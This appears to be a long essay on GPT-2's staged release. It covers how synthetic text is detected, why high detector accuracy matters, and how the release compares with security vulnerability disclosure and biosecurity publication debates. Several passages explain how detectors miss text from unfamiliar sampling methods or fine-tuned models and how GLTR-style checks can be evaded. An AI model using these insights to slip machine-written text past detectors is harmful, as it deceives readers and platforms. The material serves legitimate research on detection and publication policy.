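OpenAI found in November that RoBERTa, another language model, was consistently more accurate at detecting GPT-2's output than a GPT-2 model of equal size when both were fine-tuned for the task. This contradicts the reasoning above, which predicts that GPT-2 should be the best detector of its own output. RoBERTa fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so it differs from GPT-2 in design and is poorly suited to writing. The larger RoBERTa detector had 356 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2.

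Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted the Grover paper, and *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) later noted the same conflict. The Grover team tested BERT but not RoBERTa, and used only news, so both results may be correct. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that a model that reads in both directions, though almost twice as large, beat their one-directional detector by more than five points on news.

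Cohen said in August 2019 that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for identifying their own text. The Grover paper gave him good reason to think so, but OpenAI's later tests suggest he was wrong about GPT-2.

### Would publishing sample texts have been enough?

A RoBERTa detector's accuracy depended on which model's text it was trained on, and training on the full GPT-2's text carried over better to other models than training on the smallest's. A detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was 99.2% accurate on that model's output but only 85.0% accurate on the full model's. One trained on the full model's nucleus-sampled text was between 94.4% and 97.1% accurate on all four models and all three sampling methods that OpenAI tried.

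This supports one of Zellers's complaints, that OpenAI had shown journalists the full model while giving researchers a weaker one. From February to May, a researcher who wanted thousands of examples to train a detector could produce them only with the smallest GPT-2, which was a poor substitute. But OpenAI largely solved this problem in May by publishing 500,000 samples from the full model without releasing its weights.

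In the Grover team's experiments, a detector trained with between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model did little better than guessing. Adding several thousand articles from the 355-million-parameter version raised its accuracy to about 78%. With 5,000 articles from the largest model it reached 92%, and with more it reached 98%. A smaller public model was therefore some help in detecting a larger private model's output, but samples from the larger model helped much more.

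However, OpenAI's collection included only text drawn from the full list of words and text from top-k sampling. It had none from nucleus sampling, which turned out to be the hardest to detect. This mattered because detectors can fail badly on text from a sampling method they weren't trained on. RoBERTa detectors trained only on top-k text from the larger models were about 99% accurate on more top-k text, but did no better than guessing on text drawn from the full list. OpenAI could have added nucleus samples at any time, but outsiders needed the model's weights to make their own.

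Fine-tuning gives defenders an even better reason to have the weights. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for the probability test, detection accuracy fell from at least 83% to 76%. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover's online detector missed most of the passages generated by their four extremist versions of GPT-2, although it had done much better on ordinary GPT-2 text. No developer can publish samples from every version somebody might make, but a defender with the weights could guess what an extremist group would train on, make a similar version, and collect samples from it.

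However, evaders also need the weights to fine-tune a model. As long as OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 to itself, nobody outside its partnerships could make an extremist version of it, so defenders had little need to detect one. Releasing the weights helps defenders, but it also makes the threat they face much easier to carry out. The argument for release is stronger once a comparable model is circulating, as one was from August 2019, because evaders can already fine-tune that one.

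Zellers worried most about adversaries who secretly train their own models, which leaves defenders without weights or samples. Defenders therefore need practice on some strong generator, though it doesn't have to be GPT-2. His team's detector, which had learned only from Grover's articles, flagged 96% of GPT-2's news articles. This is encouraging, but Middlebury's results suggest that this ability doesn't extend to models fine-tuned for a different kind of writing.

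A broad enough collection of samples from the original GPT-2 would have given defenders most of what they needed to detect its output. The weights would mainly have helped them prepare for new sampling methods and altered copies of the model.

### Helping people spot synthetic text

GLTR, a free tool from Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, uses a language model to help people judge for themselves whether a machine wrote a passage. The idea is that if a language model can easily predict most of the words, another language model probably wrote them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) described this approach in March, a month after the GPT-2 announcement.

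GLTR colors each word by its rank in the model's predictions. A word in the top 10 is green, one in the top 100 is yellow, one in the top 1,000 is red, and the rest are purple. GPT-2's story about the unicorns comes out almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple. A New York Times article has much more red and purple, because people regularly choose words that a model ranks low.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) tested its tool on 35 students in a university class on language processing. Each student had 90 seconds to judge which of five texts were real, and then judged another five with the tool's color highlighting. Accuracy rose from 54.2%, close to chance, to 72.3%. The students always used the highlighting second, after a short tutorial, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The synthetic texts also came from a setting that favors likely words, which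 makes such texts especially easy to detect with the highlighting.

The researchers did this work without the full GPT-2. The public version of GLTR runs on the smallest GPT-2 and on BERT, and they tested their method on samples of the full model's text that OpenAI had published. They measured how often a detector would rank a random synthetic passage as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word ranks from GPT-2 scored 0.87, and word ranks from BERT, which is unrelated to the generator, scored almost as high at 0.85.

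These scores were probably too optimistic, because the human texts were children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, which are easy to tell apart from GPT-2's usual style. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) tested the same features on human web pages similar to those GPT-2 was trained on, and the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56.

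Ippolito and colleagues also compared people with software. Workers hired online were right only about half the time and tended to assume that a person had written what they read. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group did much better, but BERT was still more accurate. All the synthetic passages came from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and were about a paragraph long.

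| Sampling method | Students | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Full list of words | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for BERT. It contains few strange words, so it reads smoothly, but it overuses common ones. About 80% of it came from just 500 different tokens, compared with at least 1,100 for human writing. Software can detect this difference, but people don't notice it. The pattern is less clear for the other two methods, since the students were better at detecting nucleus-sampled text than text drawn from the full list.

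People are also better than software at catching contradictions, while software is better at catching statistical oddities, according to the 2020 survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*. Evading one often makes the text easier for the other to catch. GLTR's makers pointed out that somebody could defeat its color coding by forcing the model to use unlikely words, but the text would then become less coherent. This is a good reason to use both people and software. However, GLTR is better at raising suspicion than at removing it, because a passage full of surprising words may still be synthetic.

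### Why 95% is not enough

OpenAI thought its detector's 95% accuracy was too low for use without other evidence. In August, OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such high accuracy would be needed because synthetic text was rare.

Suppose a social network receives a million posts, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. The detector will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500. Only about one in six flagged posts will be synthetic.

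If s is the share of posts that are synthetic and a is the detector's accuracy on each kind, then

share of flags that are correct = sa / (sa + (1 − s)(1 − a))

| Accuracy | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

OpenAI measured its 95% figure on a test in which half the passages were synthetic. Under those conditions 95% of flags would be correct, which makes the detector look far more useful than it would be on a real website. If more of the posts were synthetic, each flag would be more reliable, but nearly as many people would be wrongly accused. With a tenth of the million posts synthetic, 68% of the flags would be correct, but the detector would still flag 45,000 human posts.

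Generated text is even harder to detect in short posts. OpenAI's detector passed 90% accuracy only when a text reached about 70 words, and many comments and reviews are shorter than that. So detectors were weakest on the fake comments and reviews that GPT-2 was best suited to write.

A detector can also make far fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. The Middlebury researchers saw some hope in this, because Grover missed most of their fine-tuned propaganda but labeled almost all the human text correctly. They argued that if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators would have reason to suspect that the network was using a language model.

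If a network publishes 500 synthetic posts and Grover catches 2% of them, it flags ten. If Grover wrongly flags one human post in 10,000, then 500 human posts would rarely produce even one flag, and ten would be strong evidence that the network's posts are synthetic. But if it wrongly flags one in 100, then 500 human posts would produce about five flags, and ten would be much weaker evidence. Middlebury tested too few texts to distinguish between these two error rates.

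### Evidence outside the text

Solaiman and colleagues thought websites would have to rely heavily on metadata, which is information about a post other than its words. A website can see how long somebody took to write a post, how many accounts share an internet address, and which users are connected. Even if a thousand reviews are fluent and all different, they are suspicious if they come from one address within an hour.

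This method has a large advantage over reading the text because it doesn't depend on how good the generator is. If language models eventually reproduced human writing perfectly, a detector that saw only the words could not identify their output, but a spammer would still need accounts and internet connections. Major platforms already used metadata against spam and propaganda written by people. OpenAI took this as some reassurance that better text generators would not by themselves make large-scale abuse possible, though it did not think metadata could solve the problem completely.

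Detection from metadata also depends little on whether a developer publishes a model. Facebook did not need GPT-2's weights to notice that hundreds of accounts were acting together. But only the platform has this metadata. A teacher checking an essay or a reader checking a news article has just the text. A careful propagandist who posts a few articles by hand will also leave little metadata for the platform to detect.

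Synthetic text also isn't necessarily false or malicious. The Washington Post was already using a program called Heliograf to write reports on local sports and elections, and the GLTR researchers used its articles as examples of generated text. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles automatically, as YouTube scans videos for pornography, but they wanted people to review the results because a detector might flag real news. Their detector mostly looked for statistical traces and did not check whether an article's claims were true. As more people use language models for honest writing, knowing that a text is synthetic becomes less useful for deciding whether to remove it.

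### Detecting text from models that stay private

People became worse at recognizing synthetic text soon after GPT-2. *Real or Fake Text* (2022) cites one study in which people were only about 55% accurate on GPT-3's text, even after training, and another in which they were about 52% accurate on synthetic news articles. Other researchers found that readers rated GPT-3's writing as more human-like than writing by people.

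Readers who know what to look for can still find clues. For *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans* (2025), native speakers of several languages compared human writing with text from models including GPT-4. They noticed that human news and summaries contained more names, numbers and references to sources. In Kazakh, the machine-written encyclopedia articles were repetitive and flattering, rarely gave dates, and repeatedly ended sentences with the same stock phrase. A user who knows about these patterns can often edit them out, so they are more useful for catching careless users than determined ones.

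These readers did not need GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI has never published. When a company sells access to a model, anyone can collect samples of the model's writing, and such samples were the most valuable material for detectors in 2019. Outsiders cannot freely fine-tune a private model or calculate exactly how probable it makes each word. But BERT's word ranks worked almost as well as GPT-2's, which suggests that an open-weight model could stand in for a private one. The GPT-2 experiments therefore give little reason to think that detection depends on developers publishing their best models. They also give little reason to expect high accuracy on today's text, since OpenAI found that larger models were harder to detect and expected this to continue.

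Keeping the weights private can help with detection, because the company can watch for misuse on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But detection then depends on the company that sells the model, and outsiders learn only about the misuse it finds and chooses to report.

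## Does the analogy with disclosing software flaws hold?

OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, but the practice fits GPT-2 only loosely. Although OpenAI warned people before it released the full model, the weakness GPT-2 exposed was people's readiness to trust fluent writing, and nobody could fix that the way a company fixes its software.

### How security researchers disclose flaws

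CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six steps. (CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software companies deal with flaws.)

1. A researcher, the finder, discovers a flaw.
2. The finder reports it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
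4. The vendor develops and tests a fix, usually a small change to the code called a patch.
5. The finder and the vendor tell the public about the flaw and the fix.
6. The people who run the software install the patch.

Security researchers now usually call this coordinated disclosure, and they use deadlines to prevent delays. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center starts planning publication 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it has agreed on another date with the person who reported the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If a patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users can install it. A vendor that has nearly finished can get 14 extra days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is a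 week. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws the team counted.

The deadline grew out of an older dispute over secrecy. In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the open publication of flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported this in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) and defended the opposite policy, full disclosure, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007).

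Schneier argued that a software flaw mostly hurts a company's customers, so the company has little reason to spend money fixing it while it stays secret. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. Then researchers announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors dismissed them as "theoretical". Vendors started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published full details. Schneier supported giving vendors advance notice, but he thought it worked only because they knew publication would follow.

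Google's experience supports him. For more than a decade its researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After its Project Zero team imposed disclosure deadlines, one vendor's response time improved by 40%. Project Zero is judging its own policy, but it has had thousands of cases to learn from, compared with OpenAI's single case.

### Who is the vendor, and what is the patch?

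| | Software flaw | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | An error in a program | People and websites take fluent, varied text as a sign that people wrote it |
| Finder | A researcher who did not cause the flaw | OpenAI, which also built the tool that exploits the weakness |
| Vendor | The maker of the program | Nobody in particular: websites, newspapers, public agencies, readers |
| Patch | A change to the code | Detectors, checks on accounts, more skeptical reading |
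| Deadline | Often 45 or 90 days | None in February, and almost nine months in the end |
| When the public hears | Usually after the patch | On the first day |

The biggest problem with the analogy is that no single company could fix the danger, as a vendor can fix a software flaw. Facebook could look for networks of fake accounts on its own site, but it could do nothing about fake reviews on Amazon or fake comments sent to a government agency. OpenAI's research partners could study the danger, but they couldn't remove it either.

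The comparison with a software patch is also weak. Once users install a patch, the published details of the flaw are of little use against them. A detector that misses some synthetic text, or a warning that some readers forget, leaves the weakness in place, so publishing the model still helps people who want to exploit that weakness.

A deadline makes sense when somebody is working toward a fix. OpenAI promised in February only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so its delay put no pressure on anyone. The delay lasted 264 days, nearly three times as long as Project Zero normally allows. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, made a similar comparison when he told Toby Shevlane and his Oxford colleague Allan Dafoe that delays in computer security often last only about a month. His comparison is a bit unfair, because society adapts more slowly than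 a programmer can write a patch. But that slowness also means a delay of a few months can achieve less.

OpenAI also reversed the usual order by announcing the weakness first and withholding the tool. The nearest equivalent in computer security is a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the affected product and gives the deadline but publishes no technical details. Project Zero thinks attackers learn almost nothing from such a notice, since all complex software has flaws. OpenAI's announcement revealed more, because it showed that a familiar design could produce convincing text if it was large enough. This encouraged others to build their own models.

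OpenAI also faced the problem Schneier had described in software, where vendors called unpublished flaws theoretical. Researchers who heard that GPT-2 was dangerous but couldn't test the claim tended to call it hype.

The analogy works better for GPT-2's biases. Those were defects in OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI was the vendor and could in principle have retrained the model before publishing it. But unlike a software company, it could not have updated copies that people had already downloaded.

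### Howard and the zero-day comparison

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, applied the security comparison to GPT-2 the day after the announcement. He did not want AI researchers to accept the equivalent of zero-day attacks, which use flaws that defenders have had no time to fix. Specialists, himself included, had warned for a while that people might misuse language models, but he thought hardly anyone took the warnings seriously until OpenAI showed what a model could do. If OpenAI had published the full model without notice, nobody could have prepared.

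He then set out a case for releasing it, because he thought that side had received little careful argument. He started with the cost of making a copy, which he estimated would take 80 graphics processors about a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000. The Brown students later put the cost of their copy at $50,000, in line with his rental estimate.

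Howard reasoned that, at those prices, withholding the model would give everyone a couple of months to prepare but would shut out small organizations. It would not stop the foreign governments he feared most, which were already running disinformation campaigns. He thought the only practical defense was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and that a large community would do this better than a few companies. He cited Wikipedia and open-source software as examples of what such communities can do.

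These examples make defense look easier than it is. A Wikipedia editor can undo vandalism in seconds and a programmer can correct shared code once for all its users, but nobody can reach everyone who has believed a false story and change their minds. Howard also assumed that defenders needed the model itself, but later tests showed that a detector could learn most of what it needed from sample texts.

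Howard did not reach a verdict on whether to release the model. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, and withholding it would leave people with fewer defenses and less understanding. "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me," he wrote. His zero-day argument suggests a compromise of warning people, waiting a few months and then publishing. OpenAI did roughly that, but the wait was useful only if somebody used it to build defenses.

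### What decides whether publication helps attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed ideas from computer security without checking whether they applied. In international relations, "offense-defense balance" means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the term to publication, asking whether a published finding helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. This comparison leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a finding could be bad for security and still be worth sharing.

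Publication adds little to attackers' abilities if they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers might make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers also often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that similar work is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both points and consider what decision they would want the whole field to make.

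To misuse published research, attackers also have to notice it and understand it, and they may need a lot more money and skill to turn it into something harmful. Sometimes they can exploit defensive knowledge, as a spammer does when he checks his posts against a public detector.

Publication therefore helps people of middling ability most, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The least able cannot use the knowledge, and the most able could have produced it themselves. In simple terms,

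share of a group that gains = share that could use the knowledge − share that could have produced it anyway

With invented figures for three groups of potential misusers, the result might look like this:

| Group | Could use it | Could have produced it | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Programmers with little money | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Governments | 100% | 90% | 10% |

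Who benefits from publication depends on what the researcher publishes. An original idea can help even a strong laboratory that would not have thought of it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Publication can give them a useful technical insight, or it can simply alert them, which is worth little if the danger was already obvious. Shevlane and Dafoe then add three factors that apply only to defense:

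- how many more people will look for a solution because of the publication
- whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system, if nobody can detect the attack, or if the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense
- how hard it is to spread the solution, which is easy if one organization can change a central system and difficult if millions of people have to change their equipment or habits

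Disclosure works well for software flaws because they score well on nearly all of these. Attackers can often find a flaw by themselves, a programmer can usually fix it within weeks, and the fix reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosure works worst for nuclear weapons, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help people protect themselves from a bomb.

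### Why beliefs are harder to patch than code

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was usually less like software than its critics assumed. AI automates things that people do, so misuse often exploits the way people deal with one another. They cite a case in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognizing colleagues by voice. That habit is almost always useful, and abolishing it would inconvenience a company every day to prevent a rare fraud.

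Generated text has the same problem. Some researchers said warning the public would be enough, but Shevlane and Dafoe shared Eric Zelikman's worry that readers would start to distrust true reports too. People in computer security often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that this doesn't help users who have no good options.

They were also doubtful about relying on detectors, partly because attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Even a working detector may be impractical. Catching synthetic voices on the telephone, for example, would mean monitoring ordinary calls and sometimes flagging innocent ones.

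They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does, but they did not estimate the fraction. Their contrast is a little too neat, since many organizations install patches late and, as they acknowledge, people are often the weakest link in computer security too. The two kinds of disclosure differ in degree, though the difference was large for GPT-2.

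### The factors applied to GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe did not give a verdict on GPT-2 itself. The table applies their factors to the release of the full model's weights at two dates.

| Factor | February 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have a similar model anyway? | Governments could train one, but most others could not | Yes, anyone could download one |
| Could attackers use it? | Programmers could, and others needed a simple tool | The same |
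| Would defenders have one anyway? | Large platforms could train one, but small websites and most academics could not | Yes |
| Would release bring in more defenders? | Some, though the announcement had already raised the alarm | A few |
| Was there an effective defense? | Only a partial one | The same, with somewhat better detectors |
| Could the defense spread? | Easily within one platform, slowly among readers | The same |

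Publishing the weights in February would probably have helped attackers slightly more than defenders. The attackers who stood to gain were programmers with little money, such as small-time spammers. OpenAI could meet much of the defenders' need with sample texts and private access, since those who would have benefited were mostly academics. By November, publishing the weights made little difference to either side.

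The stakes were low at both dates, because GPT-2 needed close supervision and its news stories did not change readers' political opinions in the Cornell tests. So the factors favor a short delay by a small margin, but they give little reason for OpenAI to have kept withholding the model for about two months after the Brown students published their copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this reasoning because it counts other groups' releases. Their rule against this is useful before anyone has published, since it stops each laboratory from using the others as an excuse. But to follow it in November 2019, OpenAI would have had to withhold a model whose equivalent was already on the internet, which would have protected almost nobody.

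They also advised researchers to assess all the models that will follow from a paper. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but within months Grover and Salesforce's CTRL had made steering easier. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to publishing the method at least as much as to publishing the weights, and OpenAI published the method on the first day.

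### The flu comparison

OpenAI had also cited biotechnology, where the best-known dispute over publication began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

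In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the full methods. Flu researchers paused this type of experiment the next month. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Supporters of publication argued that the details would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Partial secrecy had also proved difficult because officials had no workable system for giving the missing details only to scientists who needed them.

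OpenAI faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it negotiated separate agreements with research partners. The cases differ in other ways. A flu pandemic could kill millions of people, so a small chance of misuse mattered far more than it did for GPT-2. The board also wanted to withhold the method while the altered viruses stayed in secure laboratories, whereas OpenAI published its method and withheld the full model. Biologists can publish a paper and still keep the virus secure, but anyone can copy a model's weights for free once an AI laboratory publishes them.

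Biologists also had an outside panel to consult, while OpenAI decided about GPT-2 on its own. The panel could only advise, but its members did not work for the laboratories whose papers they judged.

### Borrowing procedures from other fields

In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone suggested that AI researchers copy some practices from biology as well as computer security. They described how biologists assign each microorganism to one of four risk levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and how safety officers and outside auditors check that laboratories follow them. Medical researchers also have to submit experiments on people to a review board, which reviews low-risk studies quickly and risky ones in full. An AI equivalent would let most papers through without delay. But they admitted that they had not checked how well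 these practices work in the fields they come from.

They separated hazards by who could exploit them. A "product hazard" is finished software that anyone can use, while a "data hazard" is material, such as code or trained models, that someone with technical skill can use. GPT-2's weights were a data hazard until a programmer put the released versions on a website with a text box, which made them closer to a product. Withholding the weights did not address the "attention hazard" that OpenAI had created by publishing its list of possible misuses.

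Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned against taking comfort from the absence of misuse. Potential misusers first have to learn about a technology, then make it work for them, and then find it worthwhile. A technology that nobody has misused yet could be at the first of these stages or close to the last. Access moves through the stages in only one direction, which they call an "access ratchet". By November 2019, GPT-2 was fairly far through them, since people with bad intentions had discussed it and simple tools existed, but there was little sign that misuse was worthwhile.

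Like OpenAI's later report, Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested vetting researchers once instead of for every model. They would also have tied each researcher's access to a safety level. They argued that shared procedures like these might even make research more open, because laboratories were already withholding work on their own.

Some obstacles would remain under any procedure. Two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A laboratory that refuses to cooperate can gain an advantage over those that cooperate. In some fields the goal itself is risky. For example, a program that can hold a convincing conversation could comfort people or manipulate them.

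### Crootof's case for publication norms

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the field should agree on rules for publishing research whether or not GPT-2 had been dangerous enough to withhold. The essay appeared on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, two weeks before the full release. She credited OpenAI with starting the discussion but thought it had focused too narrowly on deliberate misuse and bias. She wanted researchers to also consider accidents, slow damage to institutions, how long a harm would last, whether victims would know who had caused it, and what people would lose if the research stayed private.

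Crootof took two objections seriously. The first is that a company can use safety as a pretext for keeping valuable work to itself. She replied that a developer can describe what a model does and explain its reasons for withholding material without publishing everything, and others can then criticize bad reasons. This works only if outsiders can judge the claims, and most outsiders had no access to the full GPT-2 model.

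The second objection is that a release cannot be undone. A developer can always publish later, so a cautious one may never publish at all. Software researchers mostly avoid this problem because a patch makes a flaw safe to disclose, but AI developers usually have no equivalent fix to wait for. Crootof proposed agreeing on principles in advance, before commercial or political interests in a particular model could distort them, and suggested using peer review, research grants and legal liability to encourage people to follow them. But she did not weight the factors on her list, so two careful laboratories could apply it and reach opposite decisions.

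Dafoe and Crootof had both commented on drafts of OpenAI's announcement and later thanked OpenAI staff for help with their own work. They were not independent of OpenAI, but neither simply endorsed what it had done.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

A later group of researchers made the comparison with existing tools more precise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model that gives accurate facts about dangerous germs adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They set out six steps:

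1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

By this standard, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement was thin. OpenAI listed four misuses and noted that political groups already used fake accounts and paid trolls, which covers part of the first two steps. It acknowledged uncertainty but did not analyze defenses or measure what GPT-2 added. The Cornell tests later provided some evidence for the fourth step. OpenAI used similar reasoning in November, when it argued that the full model's output was hardly more convincing than that of the model it had already released.

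OpenAI's early analysis was not unusually poor. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven later studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left at least one step of the analysis incomplete. In their own two trial assessments, they judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in producing sexual images of real people without their consent, where the harm was already well documented and defense was difficult.

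Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The test also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ignore what others have published. It is also open to the slow drip problem. If each new model makes scams succeed one percentage point more often than the last, each release passes the test, but twenty releases raise the rate by twenty points. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing a new model with the tools of several years ago as well as with its latest rivals.

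*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically make even the simpler comparison, between open models and existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, since people may later fine-tune a model and weaken its protections. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, because nobody can yet get the same abilities elsewhere.

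### When AI favors defenders

The weakness GPT-2 exposed had no vendor to fix it. Newer models can find software flaws that vendors can patch, so coordinated disclosure applies directly to those flaws. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to look for flaws, joined the trial of early notices that Willis announced.

Models of this type could help attackers or defenders. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition held by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in a large body of code and patched 61%. The update also gives the usual arguments about which side has the advantage. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, but an attacker also has to complete several steps, and the defender could notice any of them. The time defenders have to fix a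 flaw after disclosure has fallen to days in some cases, which is less than the 30 days Project Zero allows for installing patches.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether attackers have an advantage by having AI agents attack and defend computers in live contests. It found no statistically significant advantage for attackers when defenders had to keep their systems running. The result counts against the idea that attackers always win, but both sides in the contests worked under the same constraints, whereas a hospital with old equipment and two technicians is more constrained than its attackers.

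*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with organizations like that hospital. It points out that defenders benefit from better tools only if they invest in using them, and that a defender who spends nothing will lose to an attacker who spends something. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to countries that, unlike their adversaries, cannot get the best models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules.

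According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical industries hesitate to adopt AI tools that have no standard quality checks, while attackers can tolerate frequent failures. AI can also slow the disclosure process. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how people use language models to write plausible but false reports of flaws in seconds, which experts then spend hours or days checking.

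AI is therefore most likely to help defenders who get a model early and have the staff to act on what it finds. This gives a developer a stronger reason to hold back a model that finds software flaws than OpenAI had with GPT-2. If software makers can use the model first, they can repair their products before attackers get a similar one, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing in 2026. Setting a deadline is still hard, because a vendor can finish fixing one reported flaw but a capable model keeps finding more, so the developer has to decide how much repair is enough.

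## How did restraint come to depend on thresholds set in advance?

OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 when it decided the model was worrying enough to withhold. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have had written rules specifying which abilities in a future model would require stronger safeguards or a pause. Some of the people behind those rules had worked on GPT-2, but the rules have mostly led the companies to release models with safeguards rather than keep them private.

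### What OpenAI recommended in 2019

In the final version of their report, published with the full model in November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations to AI researchers:

- develop frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of publication, with help from other disciplines and the wider public when a system will affect people outside the field
- create legal and technical arrangements that let outside researchers study a model's risks before its release
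- open channels of communication between laboratories, because the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others publish

None of these is a capability threshold. The first comes closest, but the report says it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially once people fine-tuned them. Grover, for example, wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training might have made it easier to misuse in other ways. Solaiman and colleagues suggested comparing the time and expertise a person would need to produce text of a certain quality with and without the model. Later frameworks make a similar comparison for weapons and cyberattacks.

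In August 2019, Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment" because the debate had revealed "many subtle pieces" in deciding when and how to publish risky research. He did not claim that it had prevented any misuse. He was a sympathetic observer, since OpenAI was a member of his organization, and he was speaking before the full model had been released.

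In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online interface instead of publishing its weights. Shevlane developed the broader idea of structured access, in which a developer controls who can do what with a model rather than simply publishing it or keeping it secret.

### Anthropic's if-then rules

To set a capability threshold, a developer describes an ability in advance, chooses tests for it, and promises what it will do if a model passes them. The developer can then settle the rule before it has a finished model it wants to sell. In October 2019, Rebecca Crootof had recommended agreeing on principles in advance for this reason, though she did not propose thresholds.

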